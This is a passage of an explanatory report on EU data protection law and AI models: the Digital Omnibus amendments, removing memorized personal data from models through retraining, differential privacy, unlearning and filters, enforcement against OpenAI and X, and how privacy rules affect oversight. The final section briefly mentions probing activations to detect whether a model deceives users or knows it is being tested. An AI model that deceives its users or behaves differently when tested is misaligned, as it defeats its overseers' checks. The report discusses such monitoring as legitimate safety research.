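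This addition could have helped companies that publish their weights. Suppose a model has memorized a post Anna wrote under a nickname. The developer cannot tell who she is, but her neighbor can. Under the Commission's wording, the developer could have argued that the post was not personal data for the developer, even as it passed the weights to the neighbor. It could not have made this argument about a post that contained her full name.

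White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, thought the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The European Law Institute supported writing the Court's ruling into the GDPR but noted that the Commission's version departed from that ruling. The institute asked for safeguards against loopholes when a company passes on pseudonymized data, and argued that a contract forbidding the recipient to identify anyone is not enough to make the data anonymous.

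The Council removed the change early. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed its absence from a February compromise text, which also dropped the Commission's planned power to set rules on pseudonymization. Cornelißen explains that part of the idea has since returned as Article 25a. Under that article, pseudonymized data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them, but passing the data to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. In the example of Anna's nickname, this would close most of the gap for the developer that publishes its weights.

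### How the versions compare

| | Sensitive data left in a model | Legitimate interest for AI | Definition of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Remove them; if that takes disproportionate effort, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties | New Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | Depends on what each holder can identify |
| EDPB and EDPS, February 2026 | Exception acceptable in principle, for incidental and residual data | No new article needed | No change |
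| European Law Institute, March 2026 | Special rules apply only to processing with a sensitive purpose | Broader article, not limited to AI | Follow the Court's ruling, with safeguards for onward transfers |
| Council, October 2026 | Delete them; if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties | Article 88bis, with the ordinary right to object | No change, but a new article on pseudonymized data |

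The Council's draft keeps the Commission's exception for sensitive data but tightens its limits. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that by April the drafters had confined the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, to bring it into line with the Joint Opinion.

Cornelißen describes the Council's fallback as available when deletion is technically impossible. The Cypriot draft also allowed it when deletion took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. The difference could matter because retraining a model without Anna's post is always technically possible if the developer still has the rest of its data and is willing to pay. A strict test of impossibility would therefore require removal in almost every case, while a test of effort would rarely require it for a large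 model.

The European Law Institute's redraft would exempt the training of general-purpose models from the special rules, so the developer would not have to argue about disproportionate effort. It would regulate a model's output instead, which is the most practical solution for associations and invented claims. If a model has memorized Anna's diagnosis but never produced it, the redraft would protect her less than the Commission's proposal, because nothing in the special rules would oblige the developer to look for the diagnosis. The Institute also wants a broader exception for detecting bias, which a later section discusses.

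### noyb's objections

noyb is the most forceful critic of the Council's text. Its statement *AI* (2026), issued two days after the vote, argues that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, and that companies could use what people typed into social networks decades ago, even if those people were never their customers. noyb considers the Council's safeguards empty because the right to object and the general duty to organize compliance already apply. It adds that American companies would benefit most, since few European ones have comparable amounts of data or money. It also criticizes the Commission for skipping an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

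If Cornelißen's description is right, "automatically" is too strong, because companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions against the same article, also describes the leaked draft as recognizing legitimate interest as a legal basis, which is a more modest change.

noyb does have a point about how the balancing would work in practice. If the GDPR itself names AI development as a suitable case for legitimate interest, companies will cite that in every dispute, and some judges will give it weight. The argument about competition is harder to assess. Clearer rules might help small companies more, because they have fewer lawyers, but they would not give them Meta's archive of posts.

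Other critics think the Council has done too little. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June that the Council was cutting the Commission's reforms while lengthening the preamble and giving more power to interpret the rules to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, technology associations urged governments not to weaken the proposal, arguing that overlapping and contradictory rules add costs and hamper innovation. These complaints have some force for sensitive data, because a developer would still not know how much filtering is "appropriate" or how much effort is "disproportionate" until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

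A survey of people who would have to apply the rules gives noyb some support. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector oppose letting organizations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. Companies can already use personal data this way in some cases, so the answers may also reflect discomfort with current practice.

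### The negotiations in December 2026

The amendments are not yet law. The Council and the European Parliament each have to adopt a position before they can negotiate a common text with the Commission. The Council agreed on its mandate, document ST-14756-2026, on October 21.

Reports from earlier in the year that the Council had rejected Article 88c can be misleading, because the rejection was not final. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* accurately describes a compromise text of April 15 that rejected the article. In late June, however, the Council took the package off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the chair in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the article back under its new number.

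Accounts of Germany's vote also seem to conflict. noyb wrote that the Council approved the AI rule "with the support of Germany". *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both can be true, because governments voted on the whole package. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern cookie banners, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. On AI, Germany had wanted to go further than the Irish draft. noyb's *KI* (2026) describes German proposals to restrict the rights to information, correction and erasure that people have against AI companies. Germany therefore very probably voted against the package while supporting more freedom for AI training.

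Parliament has not yet decided its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found its political groups still far apart in early October, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. Until the two institutions agree and the new rules take effect, the Meta judgment applies without the proposed exception, and a developer that finds Anna's diagnosis in its model cannot rely on a right to leave it there.

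## Removing personal data from a trained model

Under current law, a developer that finds Anna's diagnosis in a model's weights will usually have to remove it. A single command could delete it from a database, but the only sure way to remove it from a neural network is to retrain the model without any copy of her post, which can cost millions of dollars. Cheaper methods either adjust the existing weights, which may leave the diagnosis recoverable, or stop the chatbot from showing it without changing the weights.

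### What Anna can demand

Suppose Anna types her name into a chatbot and it completes a forum post she wrote that mentions her diagnosis. She can ask the developer to erase the diagnosis because no exception allowed the developer to process her health data, or because she objects and the developer has no compelling reason to refuse. The developer normally has one month to respond, but can take two more if the request is complex. Nolte and colleagues note that serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

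The developer first has to find the data, which KC and colleagues note may not form a separate record. If it cannot identify Anna's data, she has to supply details that let it do so, such as the prompt that produced her post. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorized data and how to reproduce it, so that they can test unlearning methods on it. It also suggests honoring erasure requests even when none of the GDPR's grounds for erasure apply. Neither measure is required, but both can help a developer that relies on legitimate interest.

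For access requests, Nolte and colleagues propose that the developer run a series of prompts about the person or ask her to suggest some. The developer would have to warn her that the results are incomplete and may include made-up information. This is workable, but it favors people who already suspect a problem, since someone who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to know what to report.

Correction is harder still, and Anna would probably prefer erasure. If a later test shows that she has coeliac disease, the developer could try to edit the model to name the right illness, but that would add health data she never published. The edit might also fail if someone rewords the question, as happened when Nolte and colleagues edited a model to change the surname of the US president.

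An objection works best before training, when the developer can leave the objector's post out of the training data. After training, it raises the same problem as an erasure request, because the developer would have to stop storing something it cannot separate from the rest of the weights.

The GDPR does not define erasure, so it is uncertain how thoroughly a developer must remove personal data. In 2018 Austria's data protection authority accepted that a company could comply with an erasure request by anonymizing the data. Under the EDPB's test, a model contains none of Anna's data once nobody can obtain them by means reasonably likely to be used. A developer could therefore argue that an imperfect method is good enough if realistic attacks cannot extract the diagnosis. The developer would have more trouble defending a filter alone, at least for weights that other people can download.

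### When the training was unlawful

A regulator can also order erasure without a request. According to the EDPB, the regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. Any measure must be proportionate, given the risks to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data involved, and what is technically and financially feasible. The regulator may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

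Deleting a model is a last resort. It would hardly ever be justified over one stray diagnosis, but it might be if the model was built entirely from stolen medical files. Some countries' own laws go further. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in violation of data protection rules.

Ireland's regulator had also asked the EDPB whether unlawful training makes it unlawful to use the finished model. The EDPB answered with three scenarios:

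- **The developer runs the model itself, and personal data remain in it.** If a regulator orders the developer to delete the data, it cannot go on using them. Otherwise, regulators decide case by case how far the illegality carries over. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run its chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it.
- **Another company runs the model, and personal data remain in it.** That company has to check whether the developer broke the law, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The check must be more thorough if running the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data.
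- **The developer anonymizes the model before anyone uses it.** The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The law still covers any personal data that the chatbot collects from its users.

The anonymization scenario is generous to developers. A company could copy patients' forums without a valid legal basis, train a model on them, remove every recoverable trace of the patients, and still sell a model that learned about Crohn's disease from their posts. The regulator could still act against the training, and the EDPB does not rule out harsh measures, but unless the regulator imposed them, the company would keep the benefit. In the company's defense, the patients would face no further risk from the model, and a fine can punish the violation without destroying a useful product.

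Few developers of general chatbots could use this route in practice, because a model fails the EDPB's test if it can name a prime minister's party.

A business that buys access to someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB says regulators may take this declaration into account but that it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

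### False statements by ChatGPT

In April 2024, noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it in response to certain prompts. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes a second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct.

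noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results. It argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a system just as much as to data that the system shows to others. This argument suits the date of birth better than the murder story. A model that keeps giving the same wrong date may well have stored it. The story looks more like a statistically plausible invention, and if it was never in the weights, there is nothing to erase. Fine-tuning could only make the model less likely to invent it again.

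ChatGPT stopped generating the story after OpenAI made it search the web when users ask about people. noyb objects that Holmen cannot be sure the false data are gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Retraining would remove a stored claim, but the retrained model could still generate a new false one.

By June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority for the Norwegian complaint, according to noyb's case log. The complaint was still pending in November 2026, about 20 months after filing, according to a later version of the log. The Austrian complaint also went to Ireland, and Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Under Fire* reported after the Norwegian filing that the regulator had yet to resolve it.

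### Italy's fine and the Grok proceedings

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, ten days after a data breach. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before starting. According to Chiara (2025), the Garante also found that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle.

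The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, over which country's regulator should have led the case, an issue unrelated to AI. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its case and nine months before the fine.

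The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court saw no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and it held that a case remains pending until the regulator reaches a final decision.

The judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains, so the ruling does not settle whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. The Garante has temporarily removed the text of its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), according to a notice on the page. When the judgment came out, the Cross-Border Data Forum noted that the Garante might appeal, and that no other European authority had issued a final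 decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Even if the court had upheld the fine, the model would not have changed, because the Garante imposed only the fine and the campaign.

The Irish regulator's 2024 court case over X's training of Grok also left existing models unchanged. X agreed to permanently stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the earlier training had been lawful. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025.

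A similar problem came up in November 2026 with Grok Bot, X's AI agent. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing POLITICO, reported that X had trained models on information the agent had gathered about third parties, and that X suspended the practice at the regulator's request. The suspension stops further training on this information but does not remove it from models already trained on it. The same is true of the promises about private messages that the Data Protection Commission announced in December. In that statement, the Commission also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, but opting out does little about data that a developer has already used.

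### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has repeatedly made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

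These orders differ from the EDPB's scenario on anonymized models. The companies had to give up their models even if nobody could recover a picture from them, because the FTC did not want them to profit from data they should not have used. South Korea's privacy regulator took a similar approach in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored Kakao Pay's customers. Alipay had built the model with data passed on without the customers' consent.

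None of these models was a large language model. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported decision by a data protection or consumer protection authority orders a company to delete or retrain one. The closest order came from the Munich court that told Suno to stop storing six musical works in its model, but that was a copyright case about a music generator. Proportionality probably explains much of the difference. A company can replace a face recognition model fairly cheaply, whereas deleting a leading chatbot would affect millions of users and destroy an investment far out of proportion to most individual complaints.

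### Filtering the data and training again

If a developer removes every copy of Anna's post and trains a new model from random starting weights, her post cannot be in the new weights. Researchers therefore judge other methods against retraining.

It is also the most expensive method. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours on a powerful graphics chip. At two dollars an hour, retraining it would cost

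7,000,000 × $2 = $14 million

before salaries or any repetition of the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If a thousand people asked for erasure one after another, and the developer retrained each time, the bill would be $14 billion. A developer could instead collect requests and apply them all when it trains its next model. This adds almost nothing to the cost, but Anna might have to wait much longer than the GDPR's deadline while the old model stays in use.

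A method from 2019 limits how much the developer has to retrain. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and uses the majority answer. If Anna's post is in only one part, the developer retrains only that model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which would badly weaken a language model, and copies of her post could be in several parts. Nolte and colleagues add that developers cannot fit such methods to existing systems without redesigning how they build the model.

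Filtering data before the first training run is much cheaper than repairing a model later, and how much ability the model loses depends on what the filter removes. Leaving out one patients' forum makes little difference to a model's medical answers. The best evidence on removing a whole subject comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters and found no loss on unrelated tests. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

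Deduplication leaves one copy of Anna's post in the data, so it only makes memorization less likely, but it hardly reduces the model's ability. In a 2022 study, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often, with the same or better accuracy. Deduplication misses paraphrases, so a reply that retells Anna's story in other words would stay in the data.

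### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of training. To define it, compare two training runs that are identical except that one includes a record and the other does not. A training method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two runs swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no influence at all, and neither would any other, so the model could learn nothing.

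The training software calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. Suppose no record may change a particular weight by more than 1 unit and the noise is typically around 10 units. The noise then hides the effect of Anna's post. But if 10,000 patients' posts all push the weight in the same direction, their combined effect can reach 10,000 units, far more than the noise. The model can therefore learn what patients have in common without learning much about any one of them.

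Google applied this to a whole language model, VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. The model has 1 billion parameters, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² ≈ 7.4, no result of training can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with a given record as without it, apart from the tiny allowance. An attacker who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that Anna's text was in the training data could at most become

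7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1) ≈ 88%

sure of it. This is a worst case, and real attacks usually achieve much less. When Google gave the model 50 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50, it found no detectable memorization.

The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If five sequences quote Anna's post, ε for the whole post rises to as much as 10, and the factor of 7.4 rises to as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no meaningful protection. Google said that VaultGemma would essentially not have learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but could generally provide one that occurs in many. To protect Anna, the developer would have to deduplicate the data thoroughly or group all text about the same person, which is hard for the open web.

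Differential privacy greatly reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma answered about 11% of the questions in a standard trivia test correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google compared VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Factual knowledge declines most because many facts occur only a few times in the training data, and the method treats a little-known historical date the same way as Anna's diagnosis. VaultGemma is small, so its results do not show how much ability a much larger model would lose. Differential privacy also has to be part of the training from the start, so it cannot fix an existing model.

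### Unlearning

Unlearning methods change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A simple method reverses the usual training. Ordinary training reduces the model's error on a text, and unlearning increases it for the text the developer wants to remove. The software minimizes

−(error on Anna's post) + λ × (error on other text)

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting her post. The second term keeps it from getting worse at everything else, and λ sets that term's weight. A run may take minutes or hours, while retraining takes weeks.

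To find out whether unlearning works, researchers need to know what the model would be like if it had never been trained on the data. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, therefore uses 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers train a model on all the authors, have it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those authors.

Many unlearning methods appear to work when testers only question the model, but the information often remains in it. In a 2025 paper, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed this by rounding unlearned models' weights to four bits each, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper computers. With methods designed to preserve general ability, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted information before rounding and 83% after.

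Suppose a weight of 0.52 helps the model recall Anna's diagnosis, and unlearning lowers it to 0.47. If the software then rounds every weight to the nearest quarter, both numbers become 0.5, and the change is lost. Larger changes to the weights would survive the rounding, but they would also do more damage to the rest of the model.

Further training can undo unlearning too. Zora Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could reverse leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Their experiments concerned dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. A single sentence about Anna might be harder to bring back, but anyone could try with an open-weight model.

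A model can also unlearn too much. In the earlier example, successful unlearning would lower the probability of "Crohn's" after Anna Berg's name from 0.9 to about 0.002, the average for other names. If the probability fell to almost zero, a tester who tried many illnesses would notice that the model avoided Crohn's disease only for her, and could guess why. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark that tests for this kind of leak, found it in most of the methods it examined. It also found that the methods performed worse when developers had to handle requests one after another, as they would under the GDPR.

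### Removing data and suppressing output

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argue that policymakers expect too much of these methods because they confuse removing information from a model with suppressing it in the output. A model that no longer mentions Anna's diagnosis may still contain it. Even if a developer removes every copy of her post, the model may still produce her diagnosis by combining other information, such as her brother's post about his sister's illness. They also point out that whether an output does harm depends on how someone uses it, which changing the weights cannot control.

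Their criticism is convincing where it concerns guarantees. If a chatbot stops answering one question after its developer runs an unlearning program, that does not show that the developer erased anything. The distinction also explains why retraining without Anna's post satisfies a request to delete the post but might not satisfy someone who wants the chatbot never to suggest that she is ill.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, offers a partial solution. The researchers take a model whose unlearning is only superficial, add noise to a copy of its weights, and train the copy to imitate the original's answers. Since the original no longer shows the unwanted information, the copy has little opportunity to learn it. In their tests, this resisted attempts to recover the information about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80%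 of the computing power. That is a real improvement, but the method is still too expensive to use for individual requests.

Incomplete unlearning might still satisfy data protection law. Cooper and colleagues compare unlearning with complete removal, while the EDPB asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to obtain the data. If a company keeps its weights secure and an unlearned diagnosis can be recovered only by fine-tuning the model, a regulator might accept that the data are out of reach. It should not accept this for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune on a rented computer.

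### Erasing a concept from activations

The methods described so far target particular texts or subjects. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, targets a trait that a model infers, such as a user's gender. It changes the model's activations so that no linear probe can predict the trait from them better than a guess that ignores them.

The condition for this is simple. The average activations must be the same for every group:

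average activations of women = average activations of men

If the groups' average activations are equal, no weighted sum of the activations can usefully separate the groups, and Belrose and colleagues proved that the reverse is also true. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

Suppose a model has only two activations. Two women produce (3, 2) and (3, 0), and two men produce (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so they differ only in the first number. LEACE sets that number to 2 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged. Nobody can now tell the women from the men, but any other information in the second number remains.

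The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose instead that the two numbers are equally often (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for women, and equally often (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for men. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A language model has many layers that could do this calculation, so it may still use a trait that a linear probe can no longer detect.

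In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier could then no longer predict gender, but another could still predict people's occupations almost as well as before. Erasure does more damage when the model relies on the concept. When they erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several models, the models became clearly worse at predicting text.

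LEACE changes the model's activations each time the model runs, without deleting any learned associations from the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. For data protection, it can therefore limit run-time inferences but not erase Anna's post.

### Output filters

Nolte and colleagues describe several layers of protection: software can change or block the prompt, the developer can train the model to refuse requests that might identify someone, and an output filter can remove personal details from the answer before the user sees it. They suggest that some providers may be able to filter results without removing anything from the model. The EDPB lists filters among the measures that can reduce the risks of running a model.

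A filter hides the data without changing the model's weights, so the model loses no ability, but it can block legitimate answers. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely said went to prison for bribery, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. The block affected everyone with the same names, including people who might have wanted ChatGPT to mention them.

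A narrower filter could block only answers that connect Anna Berg with Crohn's disease. The developer would then have to keep a list with her name and diagnosis, which is the information she asked it to erase. It would also have to think of other wordings for the diagnosis, such as "a chronic inflammation of the gut".

### One fact about Anna, or the ability to infer illness

Removing Anna's post from a model is a different task from removing the model's ability to infer that someone is ill, and a method that works for one may be useless for the other.

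| Method | Anna's memorized post | The ability to infer illness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and retraining | Removes it, if the filter catches every copy | Removes it only if the filter also takes out most medical text | A full training run, and medical ability if the filter is broad |
| Deduplication | Makes memorization less likely | No effect | Very small |
| Differential privacy | Keeps it out if very few sequences contain it | Little effect on common patterns | A large loss of ability in VaultGemma |
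| Unlearning | Suppresses it, often without removing it | Hard to target, and further training may restore it | Some loss of ability, which grows with repeated requests |
| LEACE | No effect on the weights | Stops linear probes from reading the trait while the model runs | Worse answers where the trait matters |
| Output filter | Hides it | Hides stated conclusions, but not advice that relies on them | Blocks some legitimate answers |

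After the post is removed, the model should process Anna Berg's name like any other and assign her diagnosis no higher probability than it would for a stranger. This is a clear target that the developer can measure, and almost nobody else would notice the difference.

The ability to infer illness has no such target. To prevent the inference in the earlier calculation, the developer would have to reduce the likelihood ratio for Anna's questions from 600 to 1, so that the model treated them as no evidence of illness. A model that no longer connected flare-ups and injections with bowel disease would be of little use to a patient, and might recommend food that makes her worse.

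LEACE would have a similar problem. The model's activations differ between ill and healthy users partly because ill users ask about their illnesses. Making the average activations equal for the two groups would therefore also remove some information about what the user is asking.

Filtering out medical text might not be enough. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information in the prompt, so a chatbot that searched the web for "refrigerated injections" could find the missing connection and draw the same conclusion about Anna.

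If she is concerned about what the company does with the inference, milder remedies such as deleting stored notes about her health would serve her better than changing the weights. They would also let patients with Crohn's disease keep using the model to find out what to eat during a flare-up.

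## What restrictions would do to oversight of AI systems

Developers, regulators and outside researchers check AI systems for discrimination, deception and criminal use. They often need information about people to do this, including the kinds that data protection law restricts most. Rules meant to protect people could make it harder to find out how a model treats them. Some of these problems are documented, while others have only been argued. The same law gives regulators strong powers to inspect AI systems.

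### Testing for discrimination

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its AI hiring tool treats chronically ill people unfairly. Of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 100 are chronically ill. The tool shortlists 450 of the 900 healthy applicants and 20 of the 100 ill ones:

healthy: 450 ÷ 900 = 50%

ill: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

An auditor who knows who is ill can see the 30-percentage-point gap immediately. Without that information, the auditor sees only that the tool shortlisted 470 of 1,000 people, or 47%, and a tool that picked 47% of each group would produce the same total. Testing for another kind of bias, such as sex bias, doesn't reveal the gap. If half of each group are women and the tool treats the sexes alike, it shortlists 47% of the women and 47% of the men.

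The auditor could try to guess who is ill. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of the ill applicants and 70% of the healthy ones correctly. The people it labels as ill would then include 70 who are ill and 270 who are healthy, and the shortlisting rates would be

labeled ill: (70 × 0.2 + 270 × 0.5) ÷ 340 ≈ 44%

labeled healthy: (30 × 0.2 + 630 × 0.5) ÷ 660 ≈ 49%

The gap shrinks from 30 points to about 5, and the auditor might dismiss a gap that small as chance. The guesses would also very likely count as health data under the pharmacy ruling, so the employer would still need an exception.

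Explicit consent is one possible exception, but many applicants would rather not tell an employer about an illness. If only ten ill applicants volunteered and the tool had shortlisted two of them, the evidence of bias would be weak, because a tool that gave everyone a 47% chance would shortlist two or fewer out of ten about 8% of the time.

The EU's AI Act originally dealt with this problem in Article 10(5), which allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, and not to deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

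Article 10(5) was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but lawmakers deleted it six days earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader Article 4a. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the GDPR amendments still under negotiation. Providers of high-risk systems keep their exception. Deployers of those systems can now use it too, as can providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

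- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
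- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition would require the employer to consider testing with invented applications before using real health data. It could submit pairs that differ only in whether the applicant mentions an illness. This would show whether the mention matters, but could miss subtler clues in real applications, such as a gap of several months in someone's career.

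*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) had supported the extension in principle. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that a biased system may put more people at risk than the test does, but they were concerned about abuse. The Commission's draft had lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest, and the two bodies wanted "strictly necessary" for all systems. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the exception to bias with sufficiently serious effects. They also asked for examples, and warned that the word "may" in the draft left it unclear whether companies would have a duty to test.

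The European Parliament and Council accepted much of this. They restored the strict necessity standard, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, and gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. They also specified that companies outside the high-risk rules have no duty to test for bias. The final text lists the kinds of harm that count but has no separate test of how serious they must be.

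Lawmakers wrote an exception to deal with this conflict between data protection and oversight, but it works better for a company's internal checks than for external ones. If no other party may see the data, an independent researcher can't verify the company's result. It is unclear whether an auditor working under contract counts as another party. Once the company has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the original test.

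In March 2026, the European Law Institute asked for a broader exception for detecting bias. Article 4a, adopted four months later, may meet part of that request.

### Reading a model's internals

Article 4a covers only bias. Researchers also examine activations to find out whether a model is deceiving its users or has detected that it is being tested, and those activations may come from real people's conversations.

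Researchers can avoid much of the legal problem by using invented conversations, but this may make their tools less reliable. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial messages about users' traits worked badly on real chats. Safety teams therefore have a good reason to want real conversations.

If the team runs a probe on Anna's questions about flare-ups, it processes her health data. Legitimate interest might provide a legal basis, because the company has an interest in finding out whether its model is safe. But the company would also need an exception that covers health data. The GDPR's exception for scientific research requires a basis in EU or national law, and routine testing inside a company might not qualify. Explicit consent is another exception, but people who misuse the chatbot would be the least likely to give it.

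How much restrictions would affect oversight depends on what researchers look for and what they keep. If a probe of the model's activations returns "73% likely to be chronically ill", that result is about the user. A result such as "this answer is probably misleading" is mainly about the model, although the probe derived it from activations that the user's message produced. Researchers could also test 10,000 conversations, record only that 400 of them triggered the probe, and discard the individual results. They would still need to justify running the probe, but they would not create a new record about anyone.

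No publicly reported decision by a European data protection authority has stopped safety research of this kind. The legal risk is real, but whether it has discouraged researchers is debatable.

Better tools for extracting personal data from models could also bring more models under the law, because the EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous depends partly on the extraction technology available.

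In the earlier calculation, extracting a 50-token passage would cost more than a hundred billion dollars if the model gave each token a probability of 0.5. Now suppose that researchers find the activations involved in recalling memorized text and learn to strengthen them, which raises the probability to 0.7 per token. The average number of tries falls to

1 ÷ 0.7⁵⁰ ≈ 56 million

At 100 tokens per try and one dollar per million tokens, that costs about $5,600, so a regulator could hardly ignore the risk.

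A developer might decide it is safer not to build or publish such a tool. Once its own staff can extract Anna's diagnosis, the developer would struggle to claim that nobody is reasonably likely to do so. The proposed EU duty to remove sensitive data that a developer has identified would create a similar incentive.

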